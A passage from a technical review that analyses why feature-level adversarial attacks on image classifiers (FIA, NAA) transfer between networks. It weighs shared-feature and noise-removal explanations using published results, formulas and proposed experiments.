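Judging whether an image is authentic is an unusual task, because an image can look artificial for many reasons, such as its lighting, its texture or a badly drawn hand. Two networks might reasonably rely on different clues. Naming the main object leaves fewer parts of the image to rely on. Maps can also be similar for ordinary classification within one model family, as they were for DenseNet121 and DenseNet201. *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients* (2022) reports that different networks have similar integrated gradients for the same image,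 and gives an example.

Some of that similarity comes from the method, though. Integrated gradients multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, which is the same for every network, so with a black baseline all the maps are blank wherever the image is black. FIA's and NAA's weights don't contain this factor, so two networks could have similar integrated gradients and much less similar weights.

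Better networks also may not converge on the object. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that making vision models larger doesn't reliably improve how well their attribution maps localize.

### Measuring the damage inside both networks

Two papers from 2020 measured how an attack changes the hidden features of both the surrogate and the target. The first is *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020). Its feature distribution attack (FDA) is different from Ganeshan and colleagues' feature disruptive attack, which has the same abbreviation.

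For each class and chosen layer, the group trained a small auxiliary classifier that reads the layer's features and gives the probability of that class. The attack raises the probability of a target label $t$ at one layer, and in its strongest version also pushes the features away from their clean values. The group then used auxiliary classifiers to measure the damage at any layer $k$, which they call disruption:

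$$d_k = p\big(t \mid f_k(x^{adv})\big) - p\big(t \mid f_k(x)\big)$$

If a layer's classifier gives "bulldog" a probability of 5% before the attack and 75% after it, the disruption is 70 percentage points. Each network has its own auxiliary classifiers, so disruption can be compared between networks without matching neurons or attribution maps.

The attack strongly disrupted features throughout both the surrogate and the target when it used the layers that transferred best. A targeted version of the momentum attack mainly disrupted the surrogate's last layers. Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that features in the best layers are more specific to the task, while those near the output are more specific to the particular network. Wang and colleagues cite this paper when they explain why FIA attacks middle layers.

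The results depended heavily on the surrogate. The highest disruption in any layer of a target was about 80% with DenseNet121 or ResNet-50 as the surrogate, but only about 40% with VGG19. The best attack from VGG19 produced the chosen label on 2.3% of images, compared with 34% from DenseNet121. But in FIA's untargeted tests, VGG-16 was the best surrogate. A VGG may therefore be a good surrogate for attacks that remove evidence for the correct label, even if it is a poor one for attacks that build evidence for another label.

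*Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) measured disruption in both networks on 5,000 adversarial images per attack, with transfers in both directions between ResNet-50 and DenseNet121. The original single-layer attack disrupted the surrogate's middle layers significantly more than the target's, even at layers it hadn't attacked directly.

That attack still transferred well from ResNet-50, making DenseNet121 misclassify 90.3% of images, compared with 44.7% for the momentum attack. An attack can therefore transfer well even when much of the internal disruption is specific to the surrogate. Attacking four layers together increased the disruption inside both networks, and DenseNet121 gave the attacker's chosen label to 38.1% of images, up from 19.4%.

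Both papers predate FIA and NAA. The best argument for FIA is that the earlier attack doesn't average over altered images, so it has no comparable step for removing model-specific features. Measuring disruption with FIA's raw and averaged weights would test this. If averaging selects shared features, it should narrow the gap between the surrogate and target models.

In these papers, the strongest support for shared features comes from another experiment, in which the surrogate and the target had no training images in common. The group trained a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet121 on separate sets of 15 broad classes, with ten class names appearing in both sets. The "bird" class contained bramblings, juncos, bulbuls, jays and magpies for one network, and finches, buntings, robins, chickadees and water ouzels for the other.

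The strongest version of the attack, which used five hidden layers and the output, still made the DenseNet misclassify 77.0% of images when the ResNet was trained on a different dataset, compared with 81.8% when both networks were trained on the same one. The DenseNet gave the attack's chosen label to 63.1% and 78.5% of images, respectively. The two networks must share features that generalize across bird species, and can't be relying only on details of the same training photographs. But all the photographs came from ImageNet, and the result doesn't show whether the shared features are wings and beaks or something less visible.

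### Predictive patterns that people can't see

Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer an explanation for transfer that doesn't need recognizable parts of an object. They distinguish features by whether they predict the label and whether they still do so under attack. If $\phi_y(x)$ is the support that a feature gives to the true label, the two conditions are

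$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi_y(x)\big] \ge \rho, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} \phi_y(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of allowed perturbations. A feature that meets the first condition is useful, and one that meets the second is robustly useful. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but a small perturbation can destroy or reverse its support. A faint texture that people don't notice could be one.

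Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the main experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training image slightly so that a network would assign it a randomly chosen label, gave it that label, and trained a new network on the altered images alone. Most of the labels look wrong to a person, but the new network classified 62.0% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they shifted every label to the next class, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and accuracy was still 33.4%.

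The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that predict the classes. This is a problem for one step in FIA's argument. Wang and colleagues cite Ilyas and colleagues to show that networks use imperceptible signals, but treat those signals as model-specific. If a new network can learn them from the data, other networks can share them.

The two explanations can both be partly true. A faint fur texture lies on the dog, so weights that depend on it would fall on the object. A neuron that normally detects ears may also respond to a faint pattern that looks nothing like an ear. FIA could then correctly identify the ear neuron as important, but suppress it by exploiting its non-robust response to that pattern.

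Crawford and colleagues also tested how often attacks use shared patterns. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and compared the copies' average outputs on each clean image and its adversarial version. A score of 0 means the output didn't change, and 1 means it changed as much as outputs typically differ between clean images of the two classes. The next table gives the share of successful attacks on a normally trained ResNet-50 that scored below 0.1.

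| Perturbation budget (0 to 255 scale) | Attacks with little effect on the other copies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% |
| 3 | 39.6% |
| 5 | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.2% |

Small perturbations often exploit weaknesses of a single network, while larger ones almost always change something that the retrained copies also use. This is little evidence that different architectures share features, since adversarial images made with I-FGSM on ResNet-50 rarely fool ViT, even at a perturbation budget of 16.

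One result from Crawford and colleagues supports FIA's use of random masks. They made adversarial images that fooled one network but were designed not to affect the others. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, the attacked network returned to the original label on 85.7% of these images, compared with 4.5% of ordinary adversarial images. Effects specific to one network were much more fragile under random changes, as Wang and colleagues assume. However, the networks had trained with those same random changes, whereas image classifiers don't normally train on images with randomly missing pixels. The patterns that survived may also still have been non-robust features.

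The weak results on recent adversarially trained models are consistent with this explanation, because these models rely less on fragile patterns. But the results are not conclusive, since any attack limited to small perturbations will have little effect on robust features, even if its weights identify them perfectly.

### The same pattern for every image

An attack can also transfer well without adapting much to the object. Some attackers train a generator, a network that produces a perturbation for any image in a single pass. In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) examined two such attacks, LTP and BIA, whose generators learn to change the features of one middle layer as much as possible. They found that each generator produces nearly the same pattern whatever the image shows.

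LTP's pattern consists of small circular textures. In the attacked layer of VGG-16, the pattern strongly changed one channel and moderately changed a few others, but left about 424 of the 512 channels largely unaffected. Nakka and Alahi synthesized images that activate the eight most affected channels. The images showed similar circular textures, so the attack mostly exploited one visual pattern.

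That was enough to change the predictions of 16 convolutional networks on an average of 71.5% of images, with a perturbation budget of 10. The networks evidently share some sensitivity to the pattern, which supports the second claim. But the pattern hardly depends on the object, so an attack can transfer well without finding the features of the particular object in the image.

Nakka and Alahi's own attack, NAT, trains a separate generator for each channel. (They call a whole channel a neuron.) Each generator maximizes the squared distance between the clean and adversarial activations of channel $j$ alone:

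$$\max_G \; \big\| f_k^j(x) - f_k^j(G(x)) \big\|_2^2$$

They first trained all 512 generators briefly on about 3% of ImageNet's training images, ranked them by how well their attacks transferred to DenseNet121, and fully trained the best 40. The table below gives the average share of images on which the prediction changed. For NAT with ten attempts, an image counts if any of the first ten generators changes the prediction.

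| Target models | LTP | BIA | NAT, one attempt | NAT, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional networks | 71.5% | 64.8% | 84.0% | 93.9% |
| 7 transformers | 15.5% | 18.9% | 25.0% | 44.9% |
| 18 hybrid or efficient networks | 35.4% | 32.7% | 53.6% | 74.1% |

NAT chooses its channels by testing transfer on another network, without using labels, gradient-based weights or masks. FIA and NAA don't run such a test when they compute their weights. The results suggest that many networks share channels for simple visual patterns, although sharing is much weaker with transformers. They also suggest that an attack that tries to disrupt a whole layer can concentrate on one kind of feature and miss others that transfer better.

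The strongest defense of FIA and NAA is that they compute new weights for each image, whereas a generator has to work on every image, which favors a single general pattern. LTP and BIA also maximize an unsigned change in features, so the criticism applies most directly to attacks like NRDM. Fooling a network by adding a strong texture may also work differently from weakening the evidence for its original prediction. Researchers could test how much FIA depends on the object by adding a perturbation made for one image to photographs of other objects. If it fooled the target about as often as on the original image, the particular object would matter little to the attack.

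## Evidence that averaging mainly removes noise

Averaging could make attacks transfer better even if the weights had little to do with the object. On this rival account, a gradient taken at a single image contains a lot of accidental detail from the surrogate, and an attack that follows the gradient fits that detail. Averaging gradients over many copies of the image smooths the detail away.

The original argument for FIA combines the two accounts. Wang and colleagues write that random transformations "preserve intrinsic features of objects and suppress model-specific information". Zeng and colleagues, who reuse the masks in AaF, mention only the suppression of model-specific information. If that effect accounts for most of FIA's gain, attacks that average gradients without scoring features should gain about as much.

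### What averaging does to a hidden-layer gradient

Suppose a single layer of ReLU units lies between layer $k$ and the true-class logit. Write $z$ for the activations at layer $k$. Unit $j$ computes the weighted sum $u_j \cdot z$ and outputs it if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The logit adds up the outputs with weights $v_j$:

$$l(z) = \sum_j v_j\, \mathrm{ReLU}(u_j \cdot z), \qquad \frac{\partial l}{\partial z} = \sum_{j:\; u_j \cdot z > 0} v_j u_j$$

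Each active unit adds a fixed vector $v_j u_j$ to the gradient, and each inactive unit adds nothing. The image affects the gradient only by determining which units are active. Averaging over masks therefore gives

$$\bar\Delta_k \propto \sum_j q_j\, v_j u_j$$

where $q_j$ is the share of masks under which unit $j$ is active. In a deeper network the same holds for each path from layer $k$ to the logit, and a path counts only when all the units along it are active.

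For example, suppose that a unit's input varies between masks like a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the clean image gives the mean value. The unit's vector then gets these weights:

| Input on the clean image | Weight in the single gradient | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.54 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.46 |
| −5 | 0 | 0.00 |

The two middle units have almost the same input, but the single gradient gives one full weight and the other none. A tiny change to the image could swap those weights. The average gives the two units similar weights, so small changes in the image affect it much less.

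If the network above layer $k$ is linear, it has no units that a mask could switch on or off, so every mask gives the same gradient and averaging changes nothing. This is the case at the last stage of ResNet-50.

The formula also implies that NAA's averaging has an effect only if constants are added to the network's inputs or layers, because NAA's copies differ only in brightness. If black pixels enter the network as zeros and no layer adds a constant, darkening the image multiplies every unit's input by the same positive factor. No unit switches on or off, so all 30 gradients of the logit are identical and averaging them has no effect. Real networks do add constants, including the one from subtracting an average colour before the first layer.

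The share $q_j$ depends only on the surrogate, so a unit that is active under every mask keeps its full weight even if no other network has a similar unit.

### What extra masks can't remove

To see what this means for transfer, split the gradient under mask $n$ into three parts:

$$g_n = s + r + e_n, \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_n = s + r + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e_n$$

Here $s$ is the part that the surrogate shares with other models, $r$ is specific to the surrogate but stable under masking, and $e_n$ fluctuates around zero from mask to mask. FIA draws its masks independently, so averaging over $N$ masks divides the standard deviation of the fluctuations by $\sqrt{N}$ (about 5.5 for 30 masks) but leaves $r$ unchanged.

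Suppose $s$ and $r$ both have length 1, the fluctuations have a typical length of 3, and all three are at right angles to one another. The next table gives the cosine similarity between the average and the shared part, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

| Gradients in the average | Similarity to the shared part |
|---|---|
| 1 mask | 0.30 |
| 5 masks | 0.51 |
| 30 masks | 0.66 |
| 300 masks | 0.70 |
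| 30 masks on each of four surrogates | 0.87 |

With one surrogate, the similarity can't exceed 0.71, however many masks the attacker uses. Other models can raise it further because their peculiarities differ and partly cancel. (The last row assumes that they are independent and that the attacker combines pixel gradients.)

FIA's results suggest that some of $r$ remains. Against the five adversarially trained models, switching from VGG-16 alone to the ensemble of four surrogates cut FIA's failures from 17% of images to 13%. For MI-FGSM, which doesn't use masks, failures fell from 40% to 33%. Both failure rates fell by between a sixth and a fifth. If masking had already removed most of the surrogate's peculiarities, the extra models should have helped FIA less. However, this is only one comparison, and both attacks may have improved for other reasons.

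TA-Bench provides more evidence from two methods that replace the single surrogate with many related versions of it. *LGV* (2022) fine-tunes the surrogate at a high learning rate and collects the networks produced along the way. MoreBayesian fine-tunes the surrogate to have a distribution over its parameters instead of one fixed set. Li and colleagues ran both from ResNet-50 with the strong optimizer and a budget of 8. LGV cut the targets' average accuracy to 31.8% and MoreBayesian to 27.1%, compared with 35.7% for the baseline and about 38% for FIA and NAA.

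Variation between models therefore still helped after the optimizer had varied the input. But fine-tuning changes more than the noise in the gradients, and two other retraining methods, RFA and DRA, weakened the strong attack. *LGV* also reports that adding noise to a network's parameters improves transfer.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) proposes measuring this kind of variation by retraining the surrogate on different samples of the same data and calculating the variance of the loss at the attacked image. A similar measurement for FIA's weights would show how much of the weight that survives masking is specific to one training run, but nobody seems to have made one.

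### Averaging without importance weights

The idea of averaging gradients to remove noise is older than FIA. To get cleaner attribution maps, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, averaged the pixel gradients of the class score $S_c$ over noisy copies of an image:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}(x + \xi_i), \qquad \xi_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

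Their explanation is that derivatives fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. When they changed an image too slightly for a person to notice, the derivatives for one pixel still changed significantly, even though the network classified every image along the way correctly. In their tests, a noise level of 10% to 20% of the pixel range usually worked best, and using more than 50 samples made little visible difference.

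FIA uses the same kind of average at a hidden layer, with masks instead of noise. SmoothGrad's maps are weak evidence about attacks, because Smilkov and colleagues judged them by eye and preferred to show absolute values for ImageNet images, which omit the signs an attacker also needs to get right. Smilkov and colleagues also acknowledge that SmoothGrad might work for another reason, such as noise affecting some textures more than others. Averaging would then change which features count, as well as removing random fluctuations.

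FIA's results give some support to that possibility. In Wang and colleagues' test of transformations, masking did almost 18 points better than Gaussian noise, and simple noise removal doesn't obviously explain such a gap. *AdaptGrad* (2024) suggests a partial explanation. Gaussian noise pushes some pixels outside the valid range, and the gradients there add noise that can make up as much as 12.6% of the map. Masking avoids this because blacked-out pixels stay within the valid range.

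The clearest evidence for the noise account comes from an attack on the output that uses no attribution at all. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, replaced the loss with its average over noisy copies of the image:

$$J_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)}\big[J(x + \xi)\big], \qquad \nabla J_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla J(x+\xi)\big]$$

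The second equation shows that averaging gradients is the same as following the gradient of a smoother loss. This is only approximately true for FIA, because how a mask changes the hidden features depends on the image.

Lei Wu and colleagues compared the two attacks with 100 gradients each. The ordinary attack took 100 steps, while the averaged attack took 5 steps and used 20 noisy copies at each. The perturbation budget was 15. These are average success rates over the four other networks in the test:

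| Surrogate | Ordinary gradient | Averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 57% | 84% |
| ResNet-152 | 50% | 78% |
| ResNet-34 | 50% | 75% |
| VGG-13 | 39% | 58% |
| VGG-19 | 41% | 64% |

The overall gain is 24 points. In its original tests on normally trained models, FIA gained between 12 and 37 points over MI-FGSM, depending on the surrogate. The two sets of tests use different networks and baselines, but averaging alone can produce a gain of that size. Some of the 24 points may come from taking fewer steps, since 100 steps give an ordinary attack more opportunity to overfit. In another test, where all the attacks took five steps, momentum alone averaged 58%, noise averaging 70% and the two together 81%, though averaging used 20 times as many gradients.

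*The Ultimate Combo* (2023) gives a theoretical reason for the improvement by proving that Gaussian noise limits how fast the averaged gradient can change with the image, and that stronger noise makes the gradient smoother. Successive steps then point in more consistent directions, which may reduce the influence of the surrogate's peculiarities. FIA's fixed weights have a similar effect, because they keep the upper part of the gradient the same at every step.

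Adding noise inside the network also works. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation*, add random noise to the features of a shallow layer and then take an ordinary MI-FGSM step. Their attack, FAUG, draws new noise at each of its ten steps and computes one gradient per step. The only averaging comes from momentum. The averages below cover seven unseen models, including transformers:

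| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | FAUG |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| DenseNet121 | 57.7% | 67.5% |
| VGG-19 | 44.1% | 55.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 45.2% | 47.9% |

In FAUG, Donghua Wang and colleagues use no importance scores, although they tune the layer and the amount of noise for each surrogate. FAUG's gains are mostly smaller than FIA's, but FIA computes four times as many gradients. The results therefore show that random variation in the features is useful by itself, but not that it can replace importance scores.

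### Interactions between parts of the perturbation

*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) makes a broader version of the argument that the object matters less than it seems. It argues that FIA, momentum, noise averaging and nine other methods all work by reducing interactions between regions of the perturbation.

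Let $v(S)$ be the increase in the surrogate's loss when the attacker applies only the regions in the set $S$ and leaves the rest of the image clean. Adding region $b$ to that set raises the loss by a further $G_b(S) = v(S \cup \{b\}) - v(S)$. The interaction between regions $a$ and $b$ is the average amount by which the presence of $a$ changes this gain:

$$I_{ab} = \mathbb{E}_S\big[G_b(S \cup \{a\}) - G_b(S)\big]$$

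where the average covers sets of the other regions, with the weighting used for Shapley values in game theory. If the perturbation has only two regions, which raise the loss by 1 and 2 separately and by 5 together, their interaction is 2. The number of other regions in $S$ is called the order of the interaction. High-order interactions depend on many regions at once.

Quanshi Zhang and colleagues argue that an attack with large interactions relies on a combination of changes that suits only the surrogate. They connect this to the class that each network ranks second. If the surrogate ranks "dog" just behind "cat", the attack will push an image of a cat towards "dog". That push may be less effective on a network that ranks another class second.

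For FIA, the argument has three steps:

1. High-order interactions make up most of the total interaction in a perturbation, and low-order ones only a small part.
2. Masking the image destroys high-order interactions more than low-order ones.
3. The resulting perturbation therefore contains mainly low-order interactions, which are usually small, so its total interaction is smaller than in an ordinary multi-step attack.

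The second step makes intuitive sense. With a drop probability of 0.3, two given pixels both stay visible under 49% of masks, but ten given pixels all stay visible under only 3%, so a pattern that needs all ten will rarely survive.

However, the paper states these steps for FIA without deriving them, although it gives formal proofs for several other methods. The masks also cover parts of the clean image, while the interactions are between parts of the perturbation, so the argument needs a further step to connect the two.

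The paper's simplifying assumptions create more difficulties:

- The attack uses cross-entropy loss. FIA instead minimizes a weighted sum of features, with weights from the true-class logit.
- A second-order approximation describes the loss, so the theory ignores any more complicated curvature.
- The perturbation doesn't significantly change which units are active.
- The attack has no sign function or clipping, although MI-FGSM uses both.

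The second assumption conflicts with the argument for FIA. Under a second-order approximation, with $\delta$ for the perturbation and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, the expression inside the average is

$$G_b(S \cup \{a\}) - G_b(S) = \delta_a^\top H_{ab}\, \delta_b$$

whatever the set $S$ contains. The average interaction is then the same at every order, so high-order interactions can't be larger than low-order ones. The first of the three steps needs the terms that the approximation leaves out.

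Under this approximation, interactions measure how much the loss curves along the perturbation, and averaging over noise generally reduces sharp curvature. The interaction account of noise averaging is therefore close to a restatement of the smoothing account.

Quanshi Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that multi-step attacks transfer less well than single-step ones, and connect this to the larger interactions in multi-step attacks. This premise is also less secure than their paper suggests, because Lei Wu and colleagues found that a five-step attack transferred better than a single-step attack for 22 of 30 pairs of networks. All eight exceptions were attacks crafted on a VGG and tested on a ResNet or DenseNet.

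The experiments support a link between interactions and transfer. On 50 images, perturbations with smaller interactions transferred better between ResNets and DenseNets. Quanshi Zhang and colleagues also built an attack, IR, that penalizes interactions directly. With ResNet-34 as the surrogate, it raised the average success rate on seven other networks from 42% to 70%.

### Giving simpler attacks the same averaging

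IR's success doesn't establish that reducing interactions is what helps. Up to a constant factor, its penalty is the total interaction, which simplifies to

$$\sum_{a \neq b} I_{ab} = \sum_a \big[v(\Omega) - v(\Omega \setminus \{a\}) - v(\{a\})\big]$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of all regions. Because of the minus signs, an attacker who reduces the penalty is rewarded for keeping the loss high when a region is missing. A simpler attack could get a similar benefit by dropping random patches of the perturbation and averaging the gradients of the ordinary loss.

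Li and colleagues tested this in TA-Bench, along with two other attacks that average gradients. VT uses gradients from noisy copies to correct each step. TAIG uses integrated gradients to decide how to change the pixels. For each attack, they built a baseline with the ordinary loss, the same changes to the image and the same number of gradients per step:

| Attack | Purpose of its special objective or correction | Copies used by the simple baseline |
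|---|---|---|
| IR | Reduce interactions between regions | Random patches of the perturbation removed |
| VT | Reduce variation between successive gradients | Random noise added |
| TAIG | Follow attributions along a path | Image darkened and random noise added |

All three baselines reduced the targets' average accuracy more than the original attacks did. Li and colleagues conclude that altering the input and averaging the gradients may be the most effective part of these methods. For TAIG, computing the attribution gave no advantage over averaging gradients from similar images. This result is the most relevant to NAA, since both methods use path-based attribution.

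This control did not include FIA or NAA. The result might not apply to them, because they average gradients at a hidden layer before the attack begins, while the three tested attacks average during the attack. However, under the strong optimizer, NAA tied with the baseline and FIA did worse than it, which is consistent with averaging mainly removing noise.

FIA could easily be tested in the same way. It uses 40 gradients, so the baseline could take ten steps with the ordinary loss, averaging gradients over four masked copies at each step. The equal-computation test in FIA's supplementary document gave the competing attacks 40 steps, so it tested whether they benefited from a longer attack rather than from more averaging at each step.

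### Removing noise may reveal shared features

The two accounts are compatible if the weights highlight shared features because averaging removes noise. In the three-part gradient above, averaging shrinks the fluctuations, so $s$ makes up a larger share of the total, without using any information about the target.

Lei Wu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient and the target's on 5,000 images, using one pair of similar networks (VGG-13 and VGG-16) and one pair of different ones (DenseNet121 and VGG-13). Averaging the surrogate's gradient over noisy copies of each image increased the similarity for both pairs, and it kept rising with the number of copies.

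They also split a ResNet-34 gradient into its averaged direction and the remainder. In the example they plotted, a small change in either direction fooled the ResNet. A small change in the averaged direction also fooled DenseNet121, but even a large change along the remainder did not alter its predicted label. The remainder was useful only against the surrogate, as the noise account predicts, while the average contained something both models used, as the shared-feature account predicts.

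Smoothness isn't sufficient by itself; a good surrogate apparently also needs gradients similar to the target's. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) trained surrogates against adversarial perturbations of different strengths. Weak adversarial training quickly made the surrogate smoother while only slightly reducing the similarity between its gradients and the target's, and transfer improved. With stronger training, smoothness hardly increased further, the gradients became less similar, and transfer fell.

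Adversarial training also changes which features a model relies on. *Defense That Attacks* used integrated gradients to compare normally and adversarially trained surrogates, and found that adversarial training shifted attention from narrow cues towards more meaningful features of the object. The better transfer from adversarially trained surrogates could come from smoother gradients, more general features, or both. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) similarly found that aligning a surrogate with another model, which should favour shared features, also flattened the surrogate's loss surface.

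These results make it hard to treat noise removal and shared features as opposites, but they don't show that the shared features belong to the object. Averaging would preserve a faint pattern that many networks have learned just as well as it preserves object parts such as an ear or a wheel.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Learnable Patch-wise Masks* (2023) provides some evidence about the object. It searches for image patches to drop so that the perturbation fits the surrogate less closely. As the search progressed, the masks settled into stable patterns that mostly kept the foreground and related areas. The paper attributes this to the label guiding every model towards the foreground, while different models use different parts of the background. This evidence comes from looking at the masks, and the paper doesn't test FIA's or NAA's weights.

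### Tests that could separate the explanations

FIA's comparison of three losses showed that averaged weights work better than raw ones, which both accounts predict. Three further tests could show why averaging helps, but there don't appear to be any published results from them for FIA or NAA.

A researcher could shuffle each channel's weights to random positions in the feature map. This would keep their sizes, signs and channel totals, but they would no longer line up with the object. If the attack transferred almost as well as with the unshuffled weights, its success would depend mainly on choosing the right channels. If it also transferred well with weights shuffled across channels, even the choice of channel would matter little.

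Another test would set all weights outside the object's outline to zero, for both the raw and the averaged gradients. If averaging helps mainly by concentrating the weights on the object, the raw gradients should then work nearly as well as the averaged ones. If averaging helps mainly by correcting noisy values and signs, the raw gradients should still work much worse.

*Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021) reports a related test in which the attacker could change only a few pixels. On ImageNet, confining the changes to the foreground lowered the success rate by an average of 5.9%, and confining them to the background lowered it by 58%. Foreground pixels are evidently much more useful for an attack, but the test did not measure transfer. It also restricted which pixels the attacker could change, while the proposed test would restrict the weights.

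Unrelated networks have no matching neurons, but the neurons of networks fine-tuned briefly from the same starting point, like those LGV collects, should still roughly match. A researcher could average the clean-image gradient over 30 such networks and compare the resulting feature weights with FIA's, which are averaged over 30 masks on one network. If attacks using the multi-network weights transferred better, that would suggest that a substantial part of FIA's weights is stable under masking but specific to the surrogate.
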